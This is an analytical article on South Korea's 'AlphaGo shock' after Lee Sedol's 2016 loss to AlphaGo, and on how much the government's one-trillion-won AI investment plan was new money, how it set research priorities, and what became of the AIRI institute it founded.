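# South Korea's "AlphaGo shock" of 2016 and the government's AI investment response

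## The match in Seoul and the Korean public reaction

Koreans use "AlphaGo shock" to mean both the public alarm after Lee Sedol, the country's best-known player of the board game Go, lost to a computer program in March 2016, and the claim that the defeat made the country aware of artificial intelligence. The program, AlphaGo, came from Google DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014. It won four of the five games, which took place in a Seoul hotel between 9 and 15 March. Two days after the last game, the South Korean government announced one trillion won of AI investment.

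### Go, Lee Sedol and AlphaGo

In Go, which Koreans call baduk, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. All stones have the same value, so players can't tell who is ahead by counting material, as they can in chess. Strong players judge the whole board at once, an ability they long described as intuition.

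Few countries take Go as seriously as South Korea. *The King of Go meets his match in a computer* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) reported that the country had two 24-hour Go television channels and a university that offered a degree in the game. Hyung-Gu Lynn, a Korea specialist at the University of British Columbia, wrote in a memo after the match's second game that *Misaeng*, a web comic and television drama featuring Go, had recently made the game even more popular. Lee had turned professional at 12 and had won 18 international titles, more than anyone except his compatriot Lee Chang-ho. At 33 he was no longer the world's top-rated player, and Lynn ranked him fourth, but no one had dominated the previous decade as he had.

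Most experts expected Lee to win easily. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, but Fan was only a second-dan professional, while Lee held the ninth dan, the highest rank, and experts who studied the games found errors in the program's play. Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, as did Ke Jie of China, then the world's number one. In *AlphaGo의 인공지능*, a February report for a Korean software policy institute, Kim, Ahn and Chu (2016) explained that people had expected humans to stay ahead for some time because Go had the largest search space of the classic games and its positions were very hard to evaluate. Knowing of Fan's defeat, they warned that this expectation might fail sooner than anyone had thought.

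AlphaGo handled both difficulties with neural networks, software that learns patterns from examples. DeepMind trained one network on some 30 million moves by strong human players and then on games the program played against itself. This network proposed likely moves, and another estimated the chance of winning from a given position. At each turn the program searched ahead through the proposed moves and chose the one with the best chance of winning, however small the margin of victory.

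### The five games

Lee resigned the first game, on 9 March, after 186 moves. "I never imagined that I would lose," he told reporters, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Defeats Lee Sedol in First Game* (2016). In the second game, a day later, AlphaGo played a move, move 37, that most professionals would not have considered. Lee said afterwards that he had never felt ahead. Commentators had trouble telling who was winning, but AlphaGo had calculated that it was ahead from about the middle of the game.

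AlphaGo won the third game on 12 March, and with it the match. Lee won the fourth game the next day, when AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves. The Chinese champion Gu Li called Lee's 78th move "divine". "This victory is priceless," Lee said, according to DW's report *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo*. He thought the program was weaker when it played black, but he asked to play black himself in the last game because he felt a win that way would be worth more. He lost that game on 15 March after 280 moves and about five hours. The Korea Baduk Association gave AlphaGo an honorary ninth dan.

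### Three kinds of shock

The match drew an enormous audience for a board game. KBS, the public broadcaster, extended its live coverage of the opening game from a planned two hours to more than four, according to China Daily's *Google's AI takes on Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul* (2016). The Jakarta Post (2016) reported that three major television networks and large screens in downtown Seoul carried the final game live, and that the contest overshadowed North Korean threats of a pre-emptive strike in the news. Figures for the online audience are less reliable. AsiaNews, in *A computer programme beats Go master for an astonishing second time*, put the South Korean online audience at more than five million by the second game, whereas the Los Angeles Times wrote of hundreds of thousands watching livestreams. The larger number may well count views rather than people.

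The term "shock" covered grief that a human had lost, fear of automation, and fear that Korea had fallen behind. The evidence for each of these feelings is different.

The grief is easiest to document among Go players. Andrew Okun, president of the American Go Association, had flown in for the match and told the Los Angeles Times that he met "much more sadness and introspection than I expected". Lynn recorded that Japan's top player, Iyama Yūta, called the first two results "frightening". In Seoul's Tapgol Park, where old men meet to play, people were talking about AlphaGo. One of the men, Choi Joo-hwa, had been sure Lee would win. "I guess nowadays computers can do everything," he said. A lawyer, Jeon Seok-jin, accused DeepMind of insulting the history of Go, arguing that AlphaGo could draw on a vast database of past games. This was a common misunderstanding. AlphaGo had learned from such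 games beforehand but did not look up its moves in them.

But many South Koreans did not grieve. The Los Angeles Times correspondent found that most marvelled at the program more than they resented it, although the Kyunghyang newspaper asked whether a world "where machines overwhelm the human race" had dawned. A columnist in The Korea Times (2016) thought many were flattered that a young Korean was representing humanity. Lee told reporters that the defeat was his, not mankind's. Google reported a surge in sales of Go boards in Korea.

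Fear of automation is harder to measure, because the polls are poor. The best-known figure from the time comes from a Korea Press Foundation survey of the general public, in which 74 percent expected the spread of AI to reduce the number of jobs. That total combines people who thought the losses would be socially tolerable with people who feared losses on a scale that could lead to riots. The Hyundai Research Institute's *AI시대, 한국의 현주소는?* (2016), which cited the survey, gave no sample size. It came out on 14 March, so respondents had seen at most a few days of the match, and some or all of them may have answered before it began. A year later, Korea Exposé's *AlphaGo and Our Future* reported that nearly nine in ten South Koreans expected the job market to shrink and 76 percent feared for their own jobs, but it named no pollster and gave no sample size. By then the question was about the "Fourth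 Industrial Revolution", the World Economic Forum's 2016 slogan for change driven by AI, data and robotics. These figures cannot show how much fear the match caused.

Newspaper coverage gives a rough sense of proportion. Lee Soo-Sang (2017), in *Analysis of Subject Category on Artificial Intelligence Discourse in Newspaper Articles*, took 525 articles on AI from the conservative Chosun Ilbo and the progressive Hankyoreh, published between January 2016 and June 2017, and sorted 1,210 passages in them by subject:

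| Subject of the passage | Passages |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI, such as medicine, assistants and cars | 305 |
| AlphaGo and its matches, all passages | 200 |
| of these, the "AlphaGo shock" itself | 36 |
| Companies and their AI business | 180 |
| The future of jobs | 58 |

Journalists at the two papers wrote about the future of jobs in about one passage in twenty. They wrote much more often about what AI could do and which companies were selling it. These counts cover eighteen months, so alarm could have been far more prominent in the week of the match. Some worries about machines had little to do with employment. In an April newspaper column, the literary critic Kim Wook-dong (2016) argued that humans would soon lose to AlphaGo again unless young people were taught literature and art.

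The remaining fear, of national backwardness, has the best evidence behind it, and most of that evidence is older than the match. The Hyundai Research Institute belongs to one of the chaebol, Korea's large family-led business groups. Its report, whose title means roughly "The age of AI: where does Korea stand?", appeared on the rest day between Lee's win and the final game. Its analysts looked at policy, industry, social preparation and technology, and found Korea wanting in all four. Some of their figures:

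| Measure | Korea | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Planned public spending on AI research, per year | 38 billion won | US: 3.28 trillion won |
| AI companies | 24 to 64 (2015) | World: 955 startups (March 2016) |
| Level of AI software, US = 100 | 75.0 | Europe 89.8, Japan 89.3, China 71.9 |
| Level of applied AI software, US = 100 | 74.0 | China 85.8, Europe 83.3 |
| AI patents in four databases, July 2015 | 306 of 11,613 | US 6,121, Japan 2,980 |

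Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. The American spending figure included the BRAIN Initiative and the European figure was for the Human Brain Project, both of which are brain research, so the gap in AI spending was probably smaller. The odd range for companies comes from a single survey that 24 of 64 firms answered. But the patent and software figures also show a gap, and the analysts could have found it without AlphaGo. They noted that the government was already drafting an AI industry policy and that the Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning had chosen AI for its technology impact assessment in 2015. The match gave their findings a wider audience. They called for more public research money, specialist training, and tax and financial support for companies, measures in which a chaebol think tank had an obvious interest.

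Politicians drew a similar lesson even faster. Won Yoo-cheol, floor leader of the ruling Saenuri Party, visited the match in its first week and told reporters that Korea needed legislation to help it create technology like AlphaGo, the Los Angeles Times reported. Unlike the sorrow over Lee, this response treated the winning program as something to copy. For *Now it's personal* in 2017, the South China Morning Post interviewed Korean professors who doubted that the attention had yet done much for the technology. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, said that AI investment had become "a popular government catchphrase" after the match in a country that had previously paid the field little attention. Kim Yeoung-hwan, a computing professor at the technical university KAIST, saw little change in Korea's strength in AI, but granted that government, business and the media had begun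 to see why it mattered.

Maeng (2018), in *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, studied press coverage before and after the match and argued that the vagueness of the term "AlphaGo shock" helped to widen support for AI. Writers soon joined it to "Fourth Industrial Revolution", which the World Economic Forum had launched only weeks before the match. Because neither phrase had a fixed meaning, people with different aims could use both and appear to agree. The argument fits the evidence above. People who mourned for Lee, feared for their jobs or wanted research funds could all speak of the AlphaGo shock, though only those who wanted funds were asking for an investment plan.

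### What lasted

Lee retired in November 2019, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". A month later he played three games against HanDol, a Korean program, and won only the first, in which he had a two-stone head start. In a 2024 interview he said that losing to AI had in a sense meant that "my entire world was collapsing" and that he could no longer enjoy the game.

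For the tenth anniversary of the match, KBS made a five-part reality series, "Unemployed Lee Se-dol", which Lee helped present to the press in Seoul on 22 October 2026. *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (Lee Yoon-seo, 2026) describes him trying jobs that AI cannot yet do, including washing high-rise windows and delivering yogurt drinks door to door. The producer said that the anniversary and Lee's legacy had inspired the series. Lee's defeat had once stood for the limits of human intellect, but the series treated his search for work lightly.

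AlphaGo's successors became ordinary tools for Go professionals. In *When AI Becomes Routine*, Kwak (2026) collected 609 YouTube videos of Korean Go commentary from 2016 to 2025, about 1,900 hours, transcribed them by machine and searched for sentences that named AI or cited its output, such as a percentage chance of winning. On BadukTV, the only channel with material from the whole decade, such sentences were practically absent in the two months before the match. They made up 0.38 percent of all sentences from March 2016 to the end of 2017, 1.35 percent from 2018 to 2020, and 2.63 percent from 2021 to 2025. In a sample of 54 recent broadcasts, a graph of the AI's estimate of each side's winning chances was on screen 98 percent of the time.

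Commentators also began to talk about AI differently. During the first AlphaGo game, one said live on BadukTV that "it might take AI longer to catch up to humans than we thought". In the period Kwak labels "Shock", 76 percent of the relevant sentences named AI explicitly, as a subject of debate. By 2021–2025 the combined share for the two broadcasters was under 40 percent, and commentators more often read out a percentage or point gap without naming its source. The early figure rests on only 72 sentences, and on BadukTV alone explicit naming recovered to about half in the last period, so the decline is less smooth than the summary suggests. Kwak also allows that commentators may see no need to name a source that is always on screen, though that would still be a big change from March 2016, when the AI's judgment was itself news.

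## The March 2016 plan and the two readings of it

On 17 March 2016, two days after Lee Sedol's last game against AlphaGo, President Park Geun-hye met officials and specialists in AI and software at Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential office. The same day, her government announced the Intelligent Information Industry Development Strategy (the March 2016 plan), written by the Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning (the Science ministry). "Intelligent information" was the ministry's term for AI together with data, cloud computing and connected devices. Supporters saw the plan as a timely response to a warning, while critics thought it was rushed, relabelled old work and mainly served large companies.

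### What the government announced

The government promised to spend one trillion won by 2020. Some of the money was for large, state-directed research programmes called "flagship" projects, and some was for training and data. The plan also called for companies to found and lead a new Intelligent Information Technology Research Institute.

Six companies agreed to join, according to The Korea Herald's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D*, a Yonhap news agency report. They were Samsung Electronics, LG Electronics, Hyundai Motor, the web portal Naver, and the two largest mobile carriers, SK Telecom and KT. Each was to contribute about three billion won, for a total of 18 billion. According to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*, the Science ministry said the companies would set up the institute first and the state would then fund its core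 research projects. The ministry wanted the institute, which was to be near Seoul, to become the "pivot" of the country's AI research.

Park also announced a science and technology council of about 20 civilian experts and officials, which she would chair. Its task was to "drastically enhance productivity in R&D investment" in general, well beyond AI. Yonhap's report led with the council and mentioned the trillion won only further down. Park told the AI meeting that faster innovation would create new industries and jobs. Unemployment among people aged 15 to 29 had just hit a record 12.5 percent, and she separately urged business leaders to back her stalled labour reforms.

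Reports of the plan's size range from one trillion won, which counts only public money, to 3.5 trillion won, which includes 2.5 trillion won that the government expected companies to invest. Dollar figures for the same one trillion won differ because of exchange rates. Yonhap gave $840 million, at about 1,190 won to the dollar, while *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023) gave $863 million, which implies a rate of about 1,159.

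### The case for a timely wake-up call

Park called AlphaGo a wake-up call and credited the "AlphaGo shock" with teaching the country "the importance of AI before it is too late". In her account, the match was a Sputnik moment, a term that comes from the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. People take such an event as proof that their country has fallen behind in a technology, and leaders use it to justify a national effort to catch up.

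Two newspapers took a similar view. Korea JoongAng Daily's editorial *The AlphaGo shock*, published on 16 March, the day before the plan, called the defeat an opportunity to "turn the tide". It blamed Korea's weakness in AI on an industrial structure built around hardware such as memory chips, and on official prejudice against software, including games. The Korea Herald's editorial *Reality check* argued that fears of machines replacing people were overblown, and that the match was valuable because it had shown the public and policymakers how far Korea trailed in AI. It said both state and private investment were too small and called the planned joint research centre "encouraging".

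Korea also had long practice in this sort of effort, which let officials move quickly. In 1961 its output per person was $92, below Cambodia's, as the South China Morning Post noted. Starting with the first five-year plan in 1962, governments directed money into chosen industries, technologies and training. They shielded the chaebol from competition and in return pushed them to invest heavily in research. By the time McFaul and colleagues wrote, the country was spending nearly 5 percent of its GDP on research and development, second only to Israel, and was a world leader in chipmaking and industrial robots. They described its AI policy as "a well-worn playbook for government-led technology adoption". The March 2016 plan fits that description closely, since the state picked a technology, recruited the largest firms and offered to pay for research on it.

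That record is strongest where someone else has shown what to build. Asian Robotics Review quoted Park Young-ah, the president of KISTEP, the state institute that evaluates and plans research spending, calling Korea an "industry-focused fast follower". She had in mind semiconductors and smartphones, which Korean firms learned to make better and more cheaply than their inventors. AI in 2016 partly fit this pattern, since DeepMind and others had published much of their work. But a country needs researchers as well as factories to catch up in AI, and Korea had few researchers.

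The better argument for the wake-up reading comes from specialists whose advice predates the match. In December 2015 a team at ETRI, the state electronics and telecommunications research institute, delivered a report to the president's science advisory council. In that report, *Proposal on National Competitiveness Elevation and Business Innovation Plan for Artificial Intelligence*, Oh, Yoon and colleagues (2015) complained that Korea had no systematic national support for AI and invested too little. Ministries were running their AI research separately, and the team wanted a national committee to bring it together. Kim Byung-woon (2016), a member of the team, went further in a journal article, *Trend Analysis and National Policy for Artificial Intelligence*, calling for a "control tower" for AI inside the presidential office. Until then, the software subcommittee of a working-level committee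 on information technology had handled AI.

Three months after the ETRI report, the president held a meeting on AI and set up a council that could settle disputes between ministries. On 10 August the council chose AI as one of its growth priorities, with a project worth 768 billion won. Specialists had already identified the problems, and the match probably prompted the president to act on them. Delay would also have had a downside. Kim reported that Japan was raising its public spending on AI research from about $75 million a year to about $170 million in 2016, and that the head of the Chinese search company Baidu had proposed a national "China Brain" project in March 2015.

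### The case for a hasty reaction

Yonhap described the gathering on 17 March as a "hastily-arranged meeting". On 14 March, with one game still to play, the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy had already brought together experts from companies, universities and research institutes to discuss industrial uses of AI. ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* reported that the ministry would raise its yearly research funding in robots, self-driving cars and drones from 13 billion to 20 billion won and create its own AI task force. Two ministries had announced separate AI programmes within four days, although the ETRI team had complained about a lack of coordination.

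The order of the work also suggests haste. In its editorial, Korea JoongAng Daily had asked for a long-term plan covering industry, society and culture. A day later the government published a plan for industry and promised one for society by the end of the year. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?*, by two of the bank's digital specialists, describes the industrial strategy as a response to "soaring public attention" and treats the two-part approach as a sign that Korea took the social effects of AI seriously. The approach could equally mean that the government announced what it could have ready in time and left the harder questions about jobs and welfare for later.

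A study from later in 2016 supports the charge of relabelling. In *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, which examined how to set priorities for the new money, KISTEP researcher Lee Dong-wook (2016) described fierce competition for research funds among ministries and companies after the government announced its spending plans. He wrote that some applicants wrapped existing projects in an "outer skin" of AI, while others grafted AI onto established industries. He didn't say how many did either. But he was well placed to know, since his institute advised the government on research budgets, and he had no obvious reason to embarrass the government.

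The government's next steps also built on existing work. On 13 May a committee under Prime Minister Hwang Kyo-ahn added intelligent information to the "K-ICT" strategy, a programme for the technology industry. According to ETNews, the revised strategy set 2018 as the date for bringing language and visual AI to market, and officials meant to use AI at the Pyeongchang Winter Olympics that year. State-funded teams had been working on language since 2013 and on vision since 2014. Continuing that research made sense, but relabelling it becomes a problem when ministers count the old work as new investment.

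Another critic, KAIST professor Lee Min-hwa, argued in ETNews' report of 15 March that large state-led development was the wrong approach. He thought challenge projects using open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse, would do more to build an "ecosystem", and that reform of the rules on big data and cloud computing was urgent. He spoke two days before the announcement, so he can't have been judging the details, but the flagship projects and the institute were both close to what he had warned against.

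Lee Min-hwa objected more to state direction than to the chaebol, but the list of founders also raises questions about the chaebol's role. All six were large companies that could afford AI research without public help. By contrast, in Exobrain, the state's language project, the Science ministry had given one of four parts to two universities, KAIST and POSTECH, and another to Saltlux, a small software company. Kim thought small firms needed help most because they lacked the staff and money to develop advanced algorithms, and start-ups had nowhere to test systems that required powerful computers. He and the rest of the ETRI team wanted the state to build a shared platform for them. But Kim also found that most Korean companies, including the big ones, were content to apply machine-learning methods that others had already proved. If the large firms were underinvesting, a government that wanted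 results in cars and phones had some reason to involve them.

The claim that the government neglected basic research is harder to support. By Lee Dong-wook's count, 87.9 percent of the state's pure research spending on intelligent information in 2016 already went to basic research or to "source" research, which develops core technologies that many products can use. But that budget predated the plan, so it doesn't show where the additional money would go. The spending also had not yet produced much academic strength. Kim put Korea's share at about 0.6 percent of the papers at three leading machine-learning conferences over the previous three years.

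South Korea was shorter of software engineers than of money. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the South China Morning Post in 2017 that the number of engineers able to develop software had fallen for more than ten years and had only recently started to recover. "We haven't trained many soldiers to fight that battle," he said. A new institute would have to hire from the same small pool as the universities and its own founders. Many companies were also slow to follow the government's lead. Korea Exposé cited a survey in which 90 percent of Korean firms knew little or nothing about the Fourth Industrial Revolution and around 70 percent were not preparing for it.

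### Did the match cause the plan?

Both readings assume that AlphaGo set the policy in motion. The record from before March 2016 supports this only in part. Kim's article lists four state projects on AI software that the government had started or scheduled by then:

| Project | Years | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Exobrain | 2013–2023 | Software that answers questions and advises professionals such as doctors and lawyers |
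| DeepView | 2014–2024 | Analysis of images and video, including early detection of disasters |
| Lifelong machine learning | 2014–2018 | Basic research on software that goes on learning |
| Superbrain | 2016–2021 | Self-learning software and networks for safety, health and the environment |

Exobrain was the most ambitious. The Science ministry presented it in May 2013 with a press release announcing that a computer would be Korea's quiz champion in 2017. IBM's Watson had beaten two human champions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, so this too looks like an attempt to match an American machine that had won a game. The budget was 107 billion won over ten years, 80 billion of it from the state and the rest from companies. The average AI project received far less, under 200 million won from the ministry in 2015. Kim also complained that officials expected results quickly.

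Officials were also discussing AI policy. The state's technology impact assessment committee took up AI at its first meeting of 2015, on 11 September. Members received the committee's *인공지능 자료집* (2015), a dossier whose first item was a government agency's paper from August 2010 on moving "beyond the mobile era to the AI era". The ETRI team delivered its report in December. Kim submitted his article on 15 February 2016, and the journal accepted it on 7 March, two days before the first game. In it he called for long-term "flagship" projects, the same word the ministry used on 17 March. The printed version cites a news report of 10 March, so Kim made at least small changes after the match had begun. But the December report was finished before Lee Sedol's defeat, and it already contained much of the same advice.

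The evidence on the institute is less clear. ETNews reported on 15 March that the Science ministry had decided to support a private research institute for intelligent information, to open in the first half of the year, along with flagship projects and a plan for society. The main parts of the announcement therefore existed before Park's meeting, but officials could have prepared them after Lee lost his first game on 9 March. Designing an institute and signing up six of the country's largest companies in little more than a week would have been remarkably fast, though. The Hyundai Research Institute also said on 14 March that the government was already drafting an AI industry policy. Some preparation before the match is therefore likely, but these reports don't prove it.

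Korea might well have produced an AI plan in 2016 without AlphaGo. Zhang (2016), in *Humans and Machines in the Evolution of AI in Korea*, linked the Science ministry's new funding for AI and cognitive science to the "Creative Economy" and a "Software Centric Society", two slogans of Park's government. SPRi, a state software policy institute, later listed other countries' initiatives from that year: Japan set up an AI strategy council in April, China issued a three-year plan in May, and the United States published a research strategy in October. AlphaGo was news in those countries too, so they are an imperfect guide to what Korea would have done without it, though none of them had seen a national champion lose at home.

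The match best explains the date of the announcement and Park's personal role in it. It may also explain the round figure of a trillion won, although no document shows how officials arrived at that number. It explains much less of the plan's content, which specialists had been recommending for months. Public interest in the match brought much more attention to an existing policy. Within days of the announcement, Park toured a Hyundai Motor assembly plant at Asan. The Korea Herald's *Park's visits Hyundai Motor assembly plant* called the visit "symbolic" of her commitment to new technology.

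Regardless of who drafted the plan or when, whether the government used the AlphaGo shock well depends partly on how much of the trillion won was new. If most of it was, the shock gave Korean researchers funding they would not otherwise have had. Lee Dong-wook estimated that only about 260 billion won was new. The answer also depends on whether the extra money reached the fields and people that had lacked funding, and whether six companies, several of them direct competitors, could run an institute that did research none of them would have done alone.

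## How much was new: the money, the research priorities and the institute

The trillion won was new money only to the extent that the government would not have spent it on AI research anyway. In late 2016, Lee Dong-wook of KISTEP estimated how much was new and set out how the state was dividing its research budget among fields. There is much less evidence about the institute.

### The money

The government allocated 135.2 billion won to research on intelligent information in its 2016 budget. From that figure, Lee Dong-wook projected what it would spend each year without a new plan, reaching 166.4 billion won in 2020. This baseline totaled 744.1 billion won for 2016–2020. Subtracting it from the announced one trillion won leaves 255.9 billion, which he rounded to 260 billion. About a quarter of the announced sum was therefore new, raising expected spending about a third above the baseline.

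The rise would have been steeper in the years the plan could affect. The 2016 budget predated the plan, so the extra money had to come in the four years from 2017. Spread evenly, it would have added 64 billion won a year to a baseline averaging 152 billion, an increase of 42 percent.

These figures are projections that depend on how fast AI budgets would have grown without the plan. Lee Dong-wook's baseline grows by about 5 percent a year. If the baseline stayed at the 2016 level, 324 billion won would count as new money. If it grew by 10 percent a year, which is plausible because governments everywhere were taking up AI, only about 175 billion would be new.

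The definition of AI matters even more. Lee Dong-wook's baseline is three and a half times the 38 billion won a year that the Hyundai Research Institute had reported in March, largely because he included brain science, chips and supercomputing. The technologies he classed as "core" AI, such as machine learning and computer vision, received 45.2 billion won in 2016, much closer to the Hyundai figure. He expected them to receive 292 billion over the five years, so if the government had spent the whole trillion on them, about 700 billion would have been new. But the plan covered "intelligent information", which was broad enough to include nearly everything in his baseline, so his lower estimate is fairer.

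The language project Exobrain shows how the new total could include old commitments. When the Science ministry started the project in 2013 with 26 research organisations, it planned three phases, Science Times reported at the time. The first ended in April 2017, and the others were to end in April 2020 and April 2023. The state's share of the budget averaged eight billion won a year. About 40 billion won of the trillion could therefore go to work the ministry had announced three years before AlphaGo came to Seoul.

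The relabelling that Lee Dong-wook described makes the estimate even less certain. If a robotics project from outside his 2016 baseline was relabelled as AI in 2018, the AI budget would grow without any additional research. Some of the 260 billion won may have been existing funding relabelled in this way.

Figures for what the government spent are scarce. Korea Exposé reported in 2017 that Park's government had put 20.2 billion won into joint public and private AI projects after the match. That is about 2 percent of the trillion won promised over five years, but it covers one type of project in the plan's first year or so, so it doesn't show whether the government kept its promise.

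Defenders of the plan can fairly reply that an increase of a third is large for a research budget, and that a public five-year promise makes the existing money harder to cut. The trillion won also compared well with Japan's commitment, which Gong Young-il of SPRi listed in February 2017 as 100 billion yen over ten years. That was roughly the same sum at the exchange rates of the time, spread over twice the period, though the two countries may not have counted the same kinds of research. Gong judged Korea's measures timely, and more systematic and specific than those of other leading countries. But he was comparing published plans, and a plan's detail is little evidence of how much of its budget is new.

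### The AI project of August 2016

In August, the president's council approved a 768 billion won AI project as one of its "national strategic projects". How much of the funding was new depends heavily on whether this money came on top of the trillion won announced in March.

If the project was wholly part of the trillion won, it took up more than three-quarters of that sum and was three times as large as the new money. At least 512 billion won would then have had to come from funds the state already expected to spend on AI. If the project was entirely separate, fully publicly funded and due by 2020, the two announcements together promised about 1.77 trillion won, of which just over one trillion was new.

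Lee Dong-wook mentioned both sums without saying how they were related. But he wrote after the August meeting and still put the room for additional investment at about 260 billion won. He is unlikely to have chosen that figure if he had expected another 768 billion on top of it. Substantial overlap is therefore more likely, though his article doesn't prove it.

The 768 billion won had also not yet been budgeted. *Kingdon의 다중흐름모형을 활용한 연구개발 정책혁신 과정 분석* (Kim Ju-hee, 2017) follows the national strategic projects from the president's agenda to the budget. The projects had to pass through a preliminary feasibility study, which is meant to restrain irrational spending decisions. Kim compares the manager of such a study to an on-off switch for the money, but finds that the manager also brought the planners and other parties towards agreement. Reviewers outside the ministry that had planned a project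 therefore influenced its funding, even when the president had put it on the agenda.

### The research priorities

AlphaGo used machine learning to beat Lee Sedol. In 2016 the South Korean state spent 2.9 billion won on machine learning as a research field, about 2 percent of its budget for intelligent information. It spent 47.6 billion won on brain science and brain engineering, more than sixteen times as much.

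Lee Dong-wook asked experts whether this division made sense. He used pairwise comparison, in which respondents judge which of two fields matters more and by how much, because this is easier than ranking a dozen fields at once. He then converted the answers into weights that add up to one within each group of fields. The experts also compared the state with private companies as the party to do the work in each field. A state role of 0.5 means an equal split.

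| Field | Group | State spending, 2016 (billion won) | Weight within group | State role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Core | 2.9 | 0.291 (1st of 6) | 0.514 |
| Language | Core | 4.2 | 0.217 (2nd) | 0.418 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Core | 23.8 | 0.181 (3rd) | 0.475 |
| Vision | Core | 10.8 | 0.139 (4th) | 0.640 |
| Big data | Supporting | 2.9 | 0.533 (1st of 3) | 0.194 |
| Brain science and engineering | Foundation | 47.6 | 0.231 (2nd of 4) | 0.843 |
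| Chips modelled on the brain | Foundation | 6.9 | 0.218 (3rd) | 0.715 |

The experts ranked machine learning first among the core technologies but gave the state its largest role in brain science. The second result is the best defence of the existing budget, because companies could expect to earn money from machine learning, while brain research might take decades to produce anything they could sell.

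It doesn't justify a gap of sixteen to one, though. The experts gave the core group a weight of 0.601 and the foundation group 0.292. Multiplying each group's weight by the field's weight within it gives machine learning about 0.175 and brain science 0.067, so the experts considered machine learning about two and a half times as important. Multiplying again by the state's role reduces machine learning's lead to about 1.6 to one. These weights can't determine a budget on their own, since brain science needs costly equipment such as scanners, and Lee Dong-wook didn't report how many experts answered. Still, equipment costs alone can't explain so large a mismatch.

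Part of the explanation is that a government can't easily move money from institutes it has already built and staffed to a newly fashionable field. The Korea Brain Research Institute and the Institute for Basic Science received 90 percent of the 25 billion won that went to supporting research organisations. The state had also long supported brain research. KAIST's Brain Science Research Centre was the main organisation in a Korean brain research programme from 1998 to 2008.

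The figure of 2.9 billion won for machine learning also understates how much of it Korean researchers were doing. Lee Dong-wook classified language and vision separately, and by 2016 researchers in both fields relied heavily on machine learning. ETNews reported in May that the government planned to finish machine-learning software for responding to cyberattacks by 2019. The figure is better read as state spending on machine-learning methods themselves than as spending on all state work that used them. But Korea was weak in those methods, as its small share of papers at the leading conferences showed.

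Private companies may have filled some of the gap. SPRi sent a questionnaire to 108 small and medium-sized AI software companies, of which 35 replied, and published the results in June 2017. Respondents most often reported having machine learning, neural network and language processing technologies. Their spending on AI research had generally risen over the previous year, and all the respondents less than four years old were investing in it. However, companies with AI work to report were probably more likely to reply.

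The experts' ranking of uses of AI also differed from the state's spending. They ranked manufacturing and intelligent robots first in importance, but these received only 8.4 percent of the 2016 budget. Medicine and diagnosis, ranked second, received 37.5 percent. Smart homes and surveillance, ranked sixth of seven, also received more than manufacturing and robots. South Korea's economy depended on exporting manufactured goods, so the low share for manufacturing is hard to defend unless officials assumed that the chaebol would pay for their own robots.

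Lee Dong-wook recommended putting the additional money into machine learning, brain-like chips and "convergence intelligence", the field that the experts ranked highest in the foundation group. He also thought the state was spending too much on big data. This second point is less convincing, because big data received the same 2.9 billion won as machine learning and the experts considered it the most important supporting technology. The experts wanted companies to do the big data work, but that does not mean the sum was excessive.

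A small share of the new money would have been enough to correct the neglect of machine learning. Lee Dong-wook expected the field to receive 18.9 billion won over five years if existing trends continued. A tenth of the extra 256 billion won would have more than doubled that. Even if three-quarters of the pledge was not new, the rest was enough to change the state's priorities, provided that officials didn't spread it across the existing programmes.

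### The institute

The institute was the most visible new part of the plan. The six companies named in March had promised a total of 18 billion won, nearly as much as Lee Dong-wook expected the state to spend on machine learning over five years.

The institute opened in October 2016, seven months after it was announced and at least three months behind schedule. Seven months is still quick for a joint venture among competitors. SPRi counted the launch among Korea's main AI policy steps of the year.

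By April 2019 the institute had changed its Korean name from the Intelligent Information Technology Research Institute to the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, keeping the English abbreviation AIRI. Its director, Kim Jin-hyung, was an emeritus professor at KAIST who had previously headed SPRi, a state policy institute, so AIRI was not very distant from government even though it was company-led. The connection is also a reason to treat SPRi's favourable verdict on Korean policy with some caution.

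In a talk for SPRi that month, Kim Jin-hyung argued that Korea needed "strategic thinking" about AI investment. He asked whether the country wanted AI as a science or as an industrial technology, what Korea was good at, and whether to concentrate on basic research, applications or products. Three years after the government announced the trillion won, Kim, who ran its flagship institute, thought these questions were still open. He named compulsory software lessons in schools and a programme for software-centred universities as Korea's most successful information technology policies. Both aimed to train people and were outside the institute's work.

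The best evidence of what became of the institute is weak. BounceWatch's *인공지능연구원 (AIRI)*, an undated entry in a directory of start-ups, lists 14 employees and two lines of work: AI for finance, intended to reach people whom financial services leave out, and AI characters that communicate with and without words. It also records a first round of investment on 28 July 2016, before the October launch, but doesn't name the investors. Such directories often go out of date, so the staff number may be wrong. If it is roughly right, the institute became a small company with two specialities, far from the "pivot" of national research that the ministry had wanted.

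Supporters could reasonably argue in 2016 that a shared institute was worth trying because no Korean company was doing enough basic AI research alone. But each founding company had reason to keep its best researchers and ideas in its own laboratories, where competitors couldn't use them.

### Park's removal

President Park, who had announced the plan, became caught up in a corruption scandal in late 2016. Investigators were investigating whether she or a close friend had pressed the chaebol to donate to two non-profit foundations that backed her policies. Fortune's *Heads of Samsung and Hyundai Among South Korean Business Leaders Probed* (2016), a Reuters report, described a parliamentary hearing on 6 December at which the heads of the largest groups testified. Fifty-three corporate groups had contributed. Samsung had given the most, 20.4 billion won, and its leader, Jay Y. Lee, denied seeking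 anything in return. The National Assembly impeached Park on 9 December, and the Constitutional Court removed her in March 2017.

Large companies had put money into the institute while the president was promoting it, as they had with the two foundations. That similarity alone doesn't establish that the institute lost money because of the scandal. The inquiry Fortune described concerned the foundations, which had nothing to do with AI.

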